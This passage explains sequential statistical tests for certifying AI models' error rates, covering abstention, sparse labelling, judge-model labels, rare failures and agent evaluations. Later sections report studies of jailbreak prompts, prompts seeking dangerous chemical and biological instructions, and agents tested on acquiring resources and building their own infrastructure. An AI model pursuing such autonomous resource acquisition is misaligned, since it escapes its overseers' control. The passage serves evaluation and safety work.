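In an experiment by Farzaneh and Simeone, a clothing-image classifier had twelve possible settings and an error limit of 20%. Picking the setting with the lowest observed error broke the limit in 53% of runs. Using a test that allowed for the number of settings broke it in 3% of runs, when up to 20% of runs were permitted to. The setting with the lowest observed error also has the strongest evidence of meeting the limit, so both methods favour the same one. The test breaks the limit less often because it certifies no setting when that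 evidence is too weak.

### Fresh labels or a split level

One remedy is to choose the candidate on one set of labels and test it on another. The tester might score all twenty models on 100 inputs, pick the best and run an ordinary 5% test on new inputs. The choice is already fixed when the new labels arrive, so the test needs no correction. If the chosen model has a 2% error rate, the whole process takes about 347 labels.

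The weak step is choosing a model based on 100 inputs. Suppose one of twenty models has a 2% error rate, the other nineteen have 5% error rates, and their mistakes are independent. The best model will then make strictly fewer errors than any other on those inputs only about 28% of the time.

The other remedy is to split α among the candidates. With twenty candidates, each is tested at a level of 0.25%, so its wealth must reach 400 instead of 20. The probability that any unsafe model passes is then at most 5%, the sum of the separate levels, however much the models' mistakes overlap. The developer may deploy any certified model, such as the cheapest to run.

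Since 400 is 20 squared, testing a model with a 2% error rate takes twice as many labels, about 493 instead of 247. But the same 493 labels can test all twenty models, so splitting is attractive when labels are the main expense.

The tester can divide α unequally among the candidates, as long as the shares are fixed beforehand. At a 2% error rate, a favoured candidate given half of α must reach a wealth of 40, which takes about 304 labels. Each of the others must reach a wealth of 760, which takes about 546.

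Sometimes running the candidates takes most of the effort. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a method that keeps a separate e-process for each candidate and most often tests those with the highest wealth, meaning the current value of the e-process. They tried it on 20 settings of a wireless scheduler, running one simulated episode per round. Three times out of four, the method tested the uncertified setting with the highest wealth, and otherwise it picked one at random. After about 335 rounds, it had found half as many reliable settings as purely random picking found in 2,000. Because each candidate's wealth is an e-process, choosing settings this way does not affect the error bound.

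### Testing in a fixed order

The tester can avoid splitting α by ordering the candidates before seeing the test data, then testing each in turn at the full 5% level and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe model can be certified only if the first unsafe model in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

With e-processes, the tester never has to declare that a model has failed. The tester runs an e-process for each model on the same samples, and certifies a model once its e-process and those of all the models before it have each reached 20 at some point. A model whose e-process grows slowly delays the models after it, and an unsafe model will usually block them permanently, so a poor order can leave safe models uncertified.

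*When to Forget* (2026) uses a fixed order to choose a policy for adapting an AI agent's context on long tasks. Each policy must keep two risks below 20%, and the method tests each risk at 2.5% so that the total is 5%. This split is stricter than necessary. Both tests could run at the full 5%, because an unacceptable policy exceeds at least one of the limits and must pass the test for that limit to be accepted.

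### What an average of e-values proves

A mixture of bets on one model averages e-values for the same null hypothesis. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) notes that such an average is valid however the e-values depend on one another.

Averaging across models tests a different null hypothesis, that *all* of them are unsafe. If the average wealth for twenty models reaches 20, that is evidence that at least one model's error rate is below the threshold. The average alone does not identify which one, because it is 20 both when every model has a wealth of 20 and when one has 400 and the rest have zero.

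To certify a model, the tester can check every group of models that contains it and require an average e-value of at least 20 in each. This is called the closure principle, and *E-values* (2019) applies it to merged e-values. The tester can certify an unsafe model only if the group of all unsafe models has an average e-value of at least 20, which happens with probability at most 5%.

Nobody has to check all the groups one by one. The hardest group for a model consists of that model and every other model whose wealth is below 20. Model i therefore passes if

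eᵢ − 20 ≥ the sum of (20 − eⱼ) over all other models j with eⱼ below 20.

If nineteen of the models each have a wealth of 10, averaging requires the remaining model to reach 210. Averaging never requires more than the 400 needed with an equal split, so it is the better choice for a tester who can read all the wealths at the same moment. Earlier peaks cannot be used, because an average of peaks is not an e-value.

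A buyer who is certifying many models may care more about the share of certificates that are false. With twenty candidates and a level of 5%, the e-BH rule certifies the k models with the highest wealth, where k is the largest number for which each of them has at least 400/k. A single model would need wealth of 400, while four would need 100 each. Farzaneh and Simeone prove that the share of false certificates is then at most 5% on average, counting the share as zero when no model is certified. Without such a limit, nearly half of the buyer's certificates could be false, as in the earlier example.

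### Retraining after a failed test

Developers often create the next candidate by retraining a model that failed its test. If they train on the samples from that test, they can't reuse them to test the new model. A model that had memorised those samples would make no errors on them, whatever its true error rate, and neither splitting α nor averaging e-values would correct this.

Fresh labels for each attempt solve this problem, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of a false certificate. With twenty attempts at α = 5%, each on a model whose error rate equals the threshold, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 64%. A developer who does not know how many attempts there will be can test attempt k at level α/(k(k + 1)), since these levels never add up to more than α. The first attempt then needs a wealth of 40 and the tenth needs 2,200, which a model with a 2% error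 rate reaches after about 634 labels.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who repeatedly changed a model and tested each version on the same 100 observations. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change passed. With 50 changes, each tested at the 10% level, at least one inferior model passed in 75% of simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that a standard measure of accuracy had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

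A tester can reuse test data across models by telling the developer only "pass" or "fail" and splitting α among the models. If the developer stops at the first pass, each new model can depend on the test data only through the fact that all earlier models failed. The list of models the developer would submit after successive failures is therefore fixed, and the tester can split α across it as usual.

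If testing continues after a pass, the list becomes a tree, because each result leads to two possible next models. Fifteen tests allow for 32,767 possible models, so splitting α equally leaves very little for each. Feng and colleagues recover some of the loss by recycling α, which means passing a successful model's share on to later ones. In a simulation with 800 test observations and mostly useful changes, equal splitting approved 2 changes on average and recycling approved 4.5. Their best method, which approved 5.5, also has the developer specify a series of hypothetical updates in advance and uses their similarity to the models actually submitted.

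### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier whose error rate is too high across all cases may still be safe on those it classifies with high confidence. Many classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, and the operator can set a cutoff below which the classifier abstains and passes the case to a person. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases answered in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the idea to deep neural networks in 2017.

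The table uses the example of a model with an 8% error rate that makes most of its mistakes on its less confident answers. The last column shows how many labelled cases it takes to certify each cutoff against the 5% threshold with the best bet, including cases the model declines.

| Cutoff | Cases accepted | Error among accepted cases | Errors as a share of all cases | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
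| Strict | 60% | 1.0% | 0.6% | about 200 |
| Medium | 80% | 3.0% | 2.4% | about 770 |
| Loose | 90% | 5.3% | 4.8% | unsafe |
| None | 100% | 8.0% | 8.0% | unsafe |

The loose cutoff shows why we must distinguish the two error measures. Out of 1,000 cases, the model answers 900 and gets 48 wrong. Those errors are 4.8% of all cases, which is under the limit, but 5.3% of the answers people receive, which is over it. The gap can be much wider. A model that answers one case in ten and gets 45% of those answers wrong errs on only 4.5% of all cases.

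Error among accepted cases, also called selective error, is the right measure when people will rely on the answers they get. It equals the errors as a share of all cases divided by the share accepted. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) bounds it by dividing an upper bound on the first quantity by a lower bound on the second. It is simpler to bet only on accepted cases, using the factor

1 + λA(θ − L),

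where A is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. An abstention leaves the wealth unchanged, and the expected factor is at most 1 whenever the selective error is at least θ.

A certificate of this kind does not cover the cases the model leaves unanswered. It also sets no minimum for how many cases the model answers, so a very strict cutoff can be safe but nearly useless. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore jointly certifies that the selective error is below its limit and that the model answers at least a chosen share of cases.

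The tester can try the cutoffs from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% level, but must stop at the first failure, even if a looser cutoff would pass. Because the order is fixed, the 5% need not be split among the cutoffs. Splitting it four ways would raise the number of labels needed for the medium cutoff from about 770 to about 1,120. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) proves that the procedure remains valid even if the selective error does not rise steadily as the cutoff loosens, which matters because a model can be wrong about some of its most confident answers.

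When the error rate is measured as a share of all cases, the tester needs no stopping rule if they use the same constant bet for every cutoff. Accepting more cases never removes an error, so the wealth for a looser cutoff is never higher than for a stricter one, and whenever one cutoff passes, all the stricter ones have passed too. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives a general proof for risks that change in only one direction as the cutoff loosens. The proof relies on the fact that a false certificate requires a wrong result at the boundary between safe and unsafe cutoffs. Xu and colleagues use e-processes to make such a guarantee hold for every cutoff chosen over time.

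Testing the strictest cutoff first can delay testing the others. A test at the 5% level needs at least 59 accepted cases, and if a cutoff accepts only 2% of cases, reaching that number takes about 2,950 labels. The tester should therefore start with a cutoff that accepts a reasonable share of cases.

### How much a classifier must abstain

Kotte asks how far abstention can go. Suppose a model has an error rate R above θ and answers a share p of cases. Its errors on the answered cases can make up at most pθ of all cases, and at worst it would have been wrong on every case it declined. So R is at most pθ + (1 − p), which means that the model must abstain on at least

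(R − θ)/(1 − θ)

of cases. For the 8% model this is 3.2%. Reaching that minimum would take a confidence score that picked out nothing but errors, which is why the medium cutoff in the table has to give up 20%.

This is an impossibility result, because no amount of data and no better test can lower the minimum. In one of Kotte's examples, language models had to extract names from news text with at most 10% error. A model with 72 billion parameters and a 24% error rate would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and one with 3 billion parameters and a 42% error rate would have to abstain on at least 35.6%.

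Kotte tested six open language models on eight datasets, covering name extraction, question answering, multiple choice and structured data. Combining these with up to six confidence scores and four error limits of 20% or less gave 716 configurations. Kotte used 60% of each dataset to choose a cutoff, scanning from strict to loose at a 10% level, and the other 40% to check it. A betting test certified 80 configurations, an empirical Bernstein bound 72 and Hoeffding's inequality 51. None of the certified configurations exceeded its error limit on the held-out data. Over five random splits, 1 of the 409 configurations certified by the betting test exceeded its limit.

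Nearly nine in ten configurations got no certificate from any method, mostly because the models' error rates were far above the limits. On one set of open questions, the average error rate was 80%, so a model would have had to abstain on at least 78% of the questions to meet a 10% limit. The choice of test mattered more when labels were scarce. When only a tenth of the data was used to choose cutoffs, the betting test certified 4.2% of configurations and the Hoeffding test certified 1.1%.

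The betting test lost its lead at looser limits. With a 30% limit, the Hoeffding test certified 42 of 179 configurations and the betting test certified 41. This may be because Kotte's version is unusually cautious. It caps λ at 0.5, runs through the samples in 22 orders and keeps the lowest final wealth. Averaging the final wealth from the 20 random orders would also have been valid and would have kept more of the evidence.

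### Certifying a model that changes during use

*Conformal Selective Acting* deals with models that keep learning after deployment. Its main example is a hospital's own language model, which is updated weekly. The contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, drug conflicts and citations. The method keeps one e-process for each of 15 confidence cutoffs, using the factor for accepted cases. It releases answers that meet the loosest cutoff certified so far, or none if no cutoff has been certified.

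Updating the model does not invalidate the bets, because the model, its confidence score and the bet are all fixed before the next answer is checked. The method divides half of α among the cutoffs, so at a total level of 5% each cutoff needs a wealth of 600. The other half covers chance variation in the share of released answers that fail. Testing the cutoffs in a fixed order would not simply replace this split, because looser cutoffs may become safe one after another as the model improves, and each is a chance to certify too early.

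The guarantee requires that failures become more common as the cutoff loosens. It also requires that a cutoff stay safe once it has become safe, or that the operator restart the tests periodically. The automatic check must also run on withheld answers, because otherwise no evidence would accumulate for looser cutoffs. Kotte proves that no method that ever releases an answer can guarantee the error limit if conditions can change arbitrarily and results are available only for released answers.

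The theorem allows the observed failure share to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers. Some excess is unavoidable because a failure on the first answer makes the share 100%.

The first experiment replayed stored answers from eight medical, financial, legal, scientific and mathematical benchmarks, with six error limits and ten repetitions each. The failure rate among released answers stayed within the limit in all 480 runs. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model failed 5.0% of the time. With a 5% limit, the method released 71.7% of the answers, and 2.6% of the released answers failed. On medical examination questions, the model failed 31.5% of the time. With a 20% limit, the method released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of the released answers failed. The method withheld 60.6% of the medical answers, whereas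 by Kotte's formula, withholding 14.4% could have been enough to meet the limit with a perfect confidence score.

The second experiment updated the models between rounds, for 10,300 rounds across five combinations of model and benchmark. The limit held in all 100 repetitions, and the method released at least half the answers in each combination. The repetitions reshuffled the same answers, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate deployments would be. The limits were between 15% and 40%, well above the 5% in the hospital's contract.

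A third experiment put the stored answers in deliberately difficult orders. The method again stayed within the limit in all 160 runs. The paper's results show that it released nothing in 9 of these 16 settings, though the abstract describes it as the only method compared that both kept to the limit and released answers in every setting.

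## Testing with few true labels

True labels, rather than predictions, usually limit a test. A classifier can process thousands of new inputs in a minute, but the tester learns nothing from a prediction until someone determines the correct answer. For example, a specialist has to read the retinal photograph, or a trained person has to decide whether the chatbot's reply is harmful. Certifying a model with a 2% error rate takes about 247 true labels, and certifying one with a 4% error rate takes more than ten times as many.

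Labelling only the convenient cases biases the result. The model in the abstention example errs on 8% of all cases, but on only 1% of the 60% it is most confident about. If the tester labels only those, because specialists get through them quickly, the model passes the 5% test after about 121 labels, but the error bound holds only for those easy cases. Labels from user complaints have the opposite bias and can make a safe model look dangerous.

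### Giving every case a known chance of a label

A random sample has no such bias, but it spends most of its labels on answers that are almost certainly right. In active labelling, the tester looks at each input and the model's answer, chooses a probability π of labelling that case, and lets a random number decide. Xu and colleagues build this into the certification test by replacing the loss L with a weighted loss,

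Z = D × L / π,

where D is 1 if the tester labels the case and 0 otherwise. A labelled error counts as 1/π, and everything else counts as zero. For any given case, the expected value of Z is

π × (L/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = L,

so the mean of Z over the population is still the error rate R. Under the null hypothesis, the factor 1 + λ(θ − Z) therefore has an expected value of at most 1, and it is a valid e-value as long as λ is small enough that the factor can never be negative.

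The tester must fix π, the probability of labelling a case, before seeing the label, and π can never be zero. Cases must then be selected for labelling purely at random, according to π. If a specialist sends back a selected case as too hard, its true labelling probability was lower than the recorded one. Counting that case as an error is safe because it can only make a certificate harder to get.

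Weighting widens the range of the loss. If the smallest labelling probability is π_min, the weighted loss Z can be as large as 1/π_min, and the wealth stays nonnegative only if the bet λ is at most 1/(1/π_min − θ). For a threshold θ of 5%, this limit is 1.053 when π_min is 1 and 0.1005 when π_min is 0.1. The usual bet of 0.632 requires a labelling probability of at least 61% for every case.

Suppose a model has a 2% error rate and flags some of its answers as doubtful, including 90% of its errors. The tester labels every flagged case (π = 1) and one in ten of the rest (π = 0.1). Z is then 1 for 1.8% of cases, 10 for 0.02% and 0 for the others, so its mean equals the 2% error rate. The best bet is only about 0.094, but even at that size, one labelled error among the unflagged cases reduces the wealth by 93%. Certification takes about 1,263 cases, compared with 247 if the tester labels everything.

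The number of labels required depends on how many cases the model flags. The table also shows the result when the tester labels half of the unflagged cases instead of a tenth.

| Share of cases flagged | Labels needed, π = 0.1 for the rest | Labels needed, π = 0.5 for the rest | Labels needed, π = 1 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 183 | 162 | 247 |
| 10% | 240 | 170 | 247 |
| 20% | 354 | 185 | 247 |

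When 20% of cases are flagged, the policy with the lower labelling probability uses 43% more labels than labelling everything, because the tester has to make very small bets. Labelling half of the unflagged cases saves labels in every row and needs only about 309 cases. A tester who wants a certificate should therefore be wary of very small labelling probabilities.

Xu and colleagues show that the probability of labelling a case should be proportional to the standard deviation of its loss, given what the tester can see of the case. A case with a 50% chance of being an error should therefore be labelled about five times as often as one with a 1% chance. They derive this rule from a lower bound on the growth rate that holds only for bets up to half the limit, so it is a guide rather than an exact optimum.

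One application is the risk-controlling prediction set. An image classifier gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, adding the most probable labels until their probabilities sum to a chosen β. A larger β gives larger sets that miss the true label less often. The method tracks a separate wealth for each β and uses the smallest β for which the wealth of every larger β has reached 1/α. The chance that it ever uses a β whose miss rate is above the limit is then at most α.

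Xu and colleagues set the limit at 10% and α at 5%, and allowed labels for 30% of cases. They compared four policies: labelling everything, labelling a random 30%, and two policies that used the classifier's own uncertainty. They ran 100 simulated trials of 2,500 labels each, and further trials of 3,000 labels each on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For any given number of labels, the two uncertainty-based policies reached smaller sets than the others. Each policy exceeded the limit in fewer than 5% of trials.

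### Correcting a cheap guess

Unlabelled cases can contribute evidence too if the tester has a proxy label for each, meaning a cheap guess at the true label from a second model or from the classifier's own confidence. Let G be the loss according to the proxy. Xu and colleagues use G for every case and correct it on the labelled ones:

V = G + D × (L − G) / π.

The correction has expected value L − G, so V has expected value L however bad the proxy is. The limit on λ is the same as for the weighted loss.

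A poor proxy makes V more variable, which slows the test. Suppose the tester labels a random tenth of cases from the model with a 2% error rate. The good proxy in the table is a judge model that flags 90% of errors and 2% of correct answers. The useless proxy flags 4% of answers at random.

| Proxy | Cases needed | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (weighted loss only) | 2,556 | 256 |
| Good judge | 1,618 | 162 |
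| Random flags | 3,840 | 384 |

In all three rows, the chance of a false certificate is at most 5%. The good judge is right about 98% of the time but saves only about a third of the labels, because errors are so rare that more than half of its flags are wrong. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, a 2026 paper on planning such studies, warns that people who count predictions as true labels overestimate a study's power and collect too few labels.

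*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) corrects the e-value's factor instead of the loss. The method computes the factor from the proxy and, on labelled cases, adds the difference between the true factor and the proxy's, divided by π. When testing a mean, this gives the same number as the formula above, because a betting factor is a straight-line function of the loss. The method also works for other e-values whose factors have known positive bounds, and the tester may retrain the proxy after each new label.

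Csillag and colleagues tried a breach test on forest-cover records, labelling about one record in 200. No method raised an alarm on an unchanged stream. On a second stream, they gradually corrupted the labels, and the corrected test raised the alarm much sooner than a test that used only the same few labels. A third test, which treated the proxy labels as true, was the fastest, but it raised the alarm before the error rate had passed the threshold. Two streams are too few to measure how often this happens, but the result shows that a test without the correction can raise an alarm too early.

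Labelling so few cases delays the alarm. With a 5% threshold and π = 0.5%, the bet in the corrected breach test cannot exceed about 0.005. Even with a perfect proxy, the test would need about 12,000 cases to raise the alarm for a model with a 10% error rate. Only about 60 of those cases would need true labels, compared with 145 for the ordinary test.

### How much to trust the proxy

The proxy can also have a weight η. For a batch with some labelled and some unlabelled cases, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error rate as

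η × (average proxy loss, unlabelled) + (average true loss, labelled) − η × (average proxy loss, labelled).

The two proxy terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any η fixed in advance. The proxy gets no weight at η = 0 and full weight at η = 1.

A tester who chooses η after seeing the batch loses this property, even with a perfect proxy. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5%, and each batch has 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. With η = 0, the estimate is the loss on the labelled case. With η = 1, it is the error rate among the 15 others. If the tester always takes the lower of the two, the estimate is zero when the labelled answer is correct and the error rate among the others when it is wrong. The average estimate is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, one-twentieth of the true error rate.

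Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate η from the previous 60 steps. The value that minimises the variance is

η = Cov(L, G) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(G)),

where n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases in a batch. If the proxy is unrelated to the true loss, this gives zero and the monitor falls back on true labels. If their correlation is ρ, the best η reduces the variance by a fraction ρ² × N/(N + n). For the good judge above, ρ is about 0.65, so 15 unlabelled cases per label reduce the variance by 39%. The proxy also widens the range of the estimate, which can run from −η to 1 + η, and the monitor has to allow for this in its bound on the running average.

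The experiments had 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In the question-answering task described earlier, a monitor using only true labels raised the alarm at about step 530, some 250 steps late. Zhang and colleagues tried five language models as proxies. With η fixed at 1, the weakest proxy brought the alarm forward only to step 528, and the strongest to step 461. Adapting η moved these alarms to steps 509 and 450. The strongest proxy shortened the delay by about a third, and adapting η helped most when the proxy was poor.

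In an image task, using the deployed model's own confidence as the proxy triggered the alarm at step 760 instead of step 790. A monitor that used no true labels never raised the alarm in the first image experiment, and its guarantee depends on assumptions about the model's confidence that are hard to check.

### Choosing items from a benchmark

Testers of language models often start with a fixed pool of benchmark questions and pay for each answer they grade. *CELEUS* (2026) chooses the next item to grade at random, with higher probabilities for items where the proxy is expected to be wrong. At each step, it adds the true losses found so far to the proxy losses of all remaining items and divides by the size of the pool. It then corrects this average using the proxy's error on the newly graded item, divided by the probability of choosing that item. The result is an unbiased estimate of the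 pool's error rate, and betting on these estimates gives a confidence interval valid at every step.

The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as proxies for much larger ones, in six pairings with 50 runs each. Each run stopped when its 95% interval was 5 percentage points wide. An ordinary betting interval needed a median of 6,889 graded items on a sentiment benchmark, 8,144 on exam questions and 15,336 on news topics. The proxy method needed 3,156, 3,242 and 5,840, which is 54% to 62% fewer. Most of this reduction did not come from the proxies, since a version with no proxy and purely random selection needed 3,844, 5,110 and 8,298 items.

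Without the weights, the estimates were off by 1 to 2 percentage points, enough to change many verdicts at a 5% threshold. In a separate simulation, an earlier method that regrouped the items using data it had already graded produced intervals that missed the true value 16.1% of the time, above the intended limit of 5%. The intervals from *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time.

An interval 5 points wide is too coarse for a 5% threshold, but a tester can continue past that width until the interval's upper end falls below 5%. The pool must also be large, because it is only a sample of the inputs the model will receive. To account for this, the method widens the interval on each side, by 0.6 points for the 68,221 sentiment items. For a pool of 1,000, it would add 4.7 points to each side, so a model could pass only if its error rate in the pool were below 0.3%.

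### Selective auditing has a different guarantee

An operator may want to catch errors during use as well as measure them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system whose decisions an expert can review and correct. The expert reviews every decision whose confidence score falls below a moving cutoff, and spot-checks the rest with a small probability γ. An error found in a spot check raises the cutoff sharply, because it represents many errors that the expert did not review. An error found below the cutoff lowers it slightly. With a target of 10% and γ = 5%, the upward step is 170 times the downward one.

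Gibbs and colleagues use α for the share of the system's errors that may escape review, not for a bound on the probability of a false certificate. Their guarantee limits the expected number of unreviewed errors to a fraction α of the expected number of all errors, so it sets no limit on the system's own error rate. A system that is wrong 80% of the time can meet a 10% target if the expert reviews enough of its decisions, and 8% of all decisions would then still be uncorrected errors. A variant limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions, which is closer to a safety threshold, but it also holds only on average.

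The simplest method can miss its target by (1/step size + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. Its guarantee is therefore weaker for more accurate models, which make fewer errors over the same number of decisions. With the step size and γ both set to 0.05, the method can miss by 4 percentage points after 1,000 errors, which a model with a 2% error rate would take about 50,000 decisions to make.

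In one experiment, GPT-5.4 voted eight times on whether each response from a language model was safe, and the share of "safe" votes was the confidence score. On 7,040 responses, of which people had judged 30% unsafe, three versions of the method all came close to their targets. On 1,361 responses to prompts written to bypass safety training, two of the three let slightly too many unsafe responses through. This second set had fewer than 300 unsafe responses, so some excess is compatible with the theory.

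An operator can use the same reviews in a certification test by recording the probability that each item would be labelled and using the weighted loss. With γ = 5%, the largest permitted bet would be about 0.05.

### When a model supplies the "true" labels

All these methods treat the labels they obtain as true, but in practice the labels may come from another model. Xu and colleagues allow them to come from a powerful language model, and *CELEUS* allows them to come from a model acting as judge. The test then certifies that the judge would mark fewer than 5% of answers as errors. If the judge catches only half of the errors and never flags a correct answer, a model with an 8% error rate has a judged rate of 4%. It will wrongly pass after about 2,659 judge labels, which cost almost nothing, and collecting more labels from the same judge only makes this wrong result more likely.

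Human labels contain mistakes too, and their effect depends on whether the model makes the same ones. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong and the reference label is wrong for a random 2% of cases. A model with a true error rate of 2% then appears to have an error rate of 3.9%, and certifying it takes about 2,270 labels instead of 247. Such noise can keep good models from being certified. If the model and its judge tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data, those errors aren't counted and bad models can pass.

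Judges have systematic preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on 400 items and found presentation-style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, while the bias from answer order was at most 0.04. Three of the judges preferred longer answers and one preferred shorter ones. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), naming the bias in the prompt raised one model's accuracy on tests of authority bias from 51% to 75%, but the remaining 25% error rate is still far above a 5% threshold. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed a judge's preference for length, which made its rankings slightly worse on data where longer answers were better.

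A tester who knows the judge's error rates can adjust the threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show that an error rate of θ corresponds to a judged rate of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ,

where TPR is the share of errors that the judge catches and FPR is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. For the good judge above, the 5% threshold becomes 6.4%. If the tester knew both rates exactly, certifying the 2% model would take about 440 judge labels and no human ones.

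Estimating the judge's error rates takes human labels, and errors are scarce. Among 300 human-labelled answers from a model with a true error rate at the 5% threshold, about 15 are errors. A judge that catches 90% of errors will catch all 15 about one time in five. Its estimated detection rate is then 100%, and the formula Feng, Shen and colleagues use to allow for uncertainty treats that estimate as exact. Their test also assumes a fixed sample size, so the tester can't keep checking the result as labels arrive. They acknowledge that using the judge as a proxy, with human labels as the truth, is more powerful, but defend their approach because it shows how good the judge is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also models the judge's two error rates, but to estimate the failure rate. For certification, using the judge as a proxy is safer because the guarantee doesn't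 depend on knowing the judge's error rates.

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, bet directly on predicted labels. They train a predictor on each labelled batch, apply it to the unlabelled cases, and compare the predictions with those from data simulated under the null hypothesis. They report gains even with few unlabelled cases and inaccurate predictions, where the usual correction helps little. However, a test of the overall error rate has to assume that the judge's verdicts on errors, and on correct answers, follow the same distributions as in the data used to build the simulation. A new model whose errors are subtler than its predecessor's would break that assumption, and the judge's verdicts alone would not reveal it.

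## Rare errors, weak subgroups and inputs chosen to cause failure

A certificate at θ = 5% bounds a model's average loss over a population of inputs. A model with a 2% error rate can be correctly certified even if it gives one catastrophic answer in every ten thousand, gets every input from a small group of users wrong, or fails whenever someone works out how to provoke it. More labels for the same test would only confirm the 2% error rate.

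### How many samples rare errors take

To rule out a rare but serious error, a tester can set the loss to 1 for that error and 0 for everything else, and lower the threshold. A model that never makes the error passes soonest. With the boldest bet, its wealth reaches 20 once

n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − θ)).

For a small threshold, this is close to 3/θ. The last column of the table gives the average under the best constant bet for a model whose rate of serious errors is 40% of the threshold (for example, a 2% rate with a 5% threshold).

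| Threshold | Samples needed if no errors occur | Average for a model at 40% of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 247 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,270 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 12,800 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 128,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 12.8 million |

At one minute per label, 3 million labels would take 50,000 hours.

A better betting rule can't reduce the numbers in the middle column. Suppose a test certifies a flawless model after n correct answers. A model with an error rate of exactly θ also gives n correct answers in a row with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, and the test must then certify that model too, because the data are identical. A valid test keeps this probability at or below α, so n can't be smaller than the number in that column. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this limit.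 The average number of error-free samples cannot fall below ln(1/α)/(−ln(1 − θ)), even if the tester decides along the way what to test next and when to stop.

Measuring each prompt more finely doesn't remove the limit either. A tester could run each prompt many times and record how often the model gives a harmful answer, instead of scoring a single answer as 0 or 1. But a share θ of prompts might produce a harmful answer every time, and a sample is just as likely to miss all of them as it is with 0-or-1 scoring.

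### Assuming something about the failures nobody has seen

Any method that needs fewer samples must assume something about the failures that the test did not find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each prompt, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, which is often tiny but not zero. It converts p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. It fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to prompts rarer than any in the test.

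They tried this on prompts written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. An alternative method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

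A developer can use such a forecast to find and fix dangerous prompts before release. It can't replace a certificate, because it sets no bound like α on the chance of a falsely reassuring answer, which was about one in three in these experiments. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### Agents that need several steps to do harm

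Some dangerous tasks take an AI agent several steps, such as acquiring resources and setting up its own infrastructure. Agents rarely complete such a task in testing, so testers divide it into milestones. For each milestone, they start the agent from a prepared state and check whether it passes.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what a tester may conclude if every run fails. They reanalyse results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. At a level of 2.5%, these 40 failures give an upper bound of 0.0881⁴, or about 0.006%, on the chance of passing all four milestones in one run. A tester would need about 61,000 failed runs of the whole task, from start to finish, to establish the same bound.

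The saving comes from multiplying four probabilities, none of them very small. But an agent in use can retry, and its chance of success depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose the agent passes each of k milestones with a small probability p, and makes B attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about Bpᵏ. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B.

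If the chance of finishing must stay within 1%, the 40 failures are enough for up to 169 attempts when the agent always starts over, or 185 by a computer-assisted calculation. They are enough for only 10 attempts when the agent keeps its progress. The gap widens for long campaigns. To keep the chance of finishing within a million attempts below 0.01%, the tester needs about 1,200 failed runs if the agent starts over and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

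These figures assume that an agent never does better in use than it did from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the audit does not test this assumption. The assumption fails if the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose a certain phrasing of the task occurs in 8.8% of cases, and the agent passes every milestone with that phrasing and none without it. Each milestone on its own then has a success rate of 8.8%, which fits the record, but the agent completes the whole task in 8.8% of cases instead of 0.006%. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route. An operator who doubts any of these assumptions should treat the 40 failures as evidence only about single steps.

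### Re-testing an agent after a change

Operators often change an agent after testing it and want to reuse the old evidence. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study agents with a gate that blocks any action a second model scores as risky. An operator who tightens the gate can still use some of the logs from past episodes. If the new gate would have allowed every action in an episode, the outcome would have been the same. If it would have ended the episode, the operator has to declare how a stopped episode counts. The operator needs new runs only when the new gate would have blocked an action and let the agent try something else, and those runs can start from a saved copy of the system at that point.

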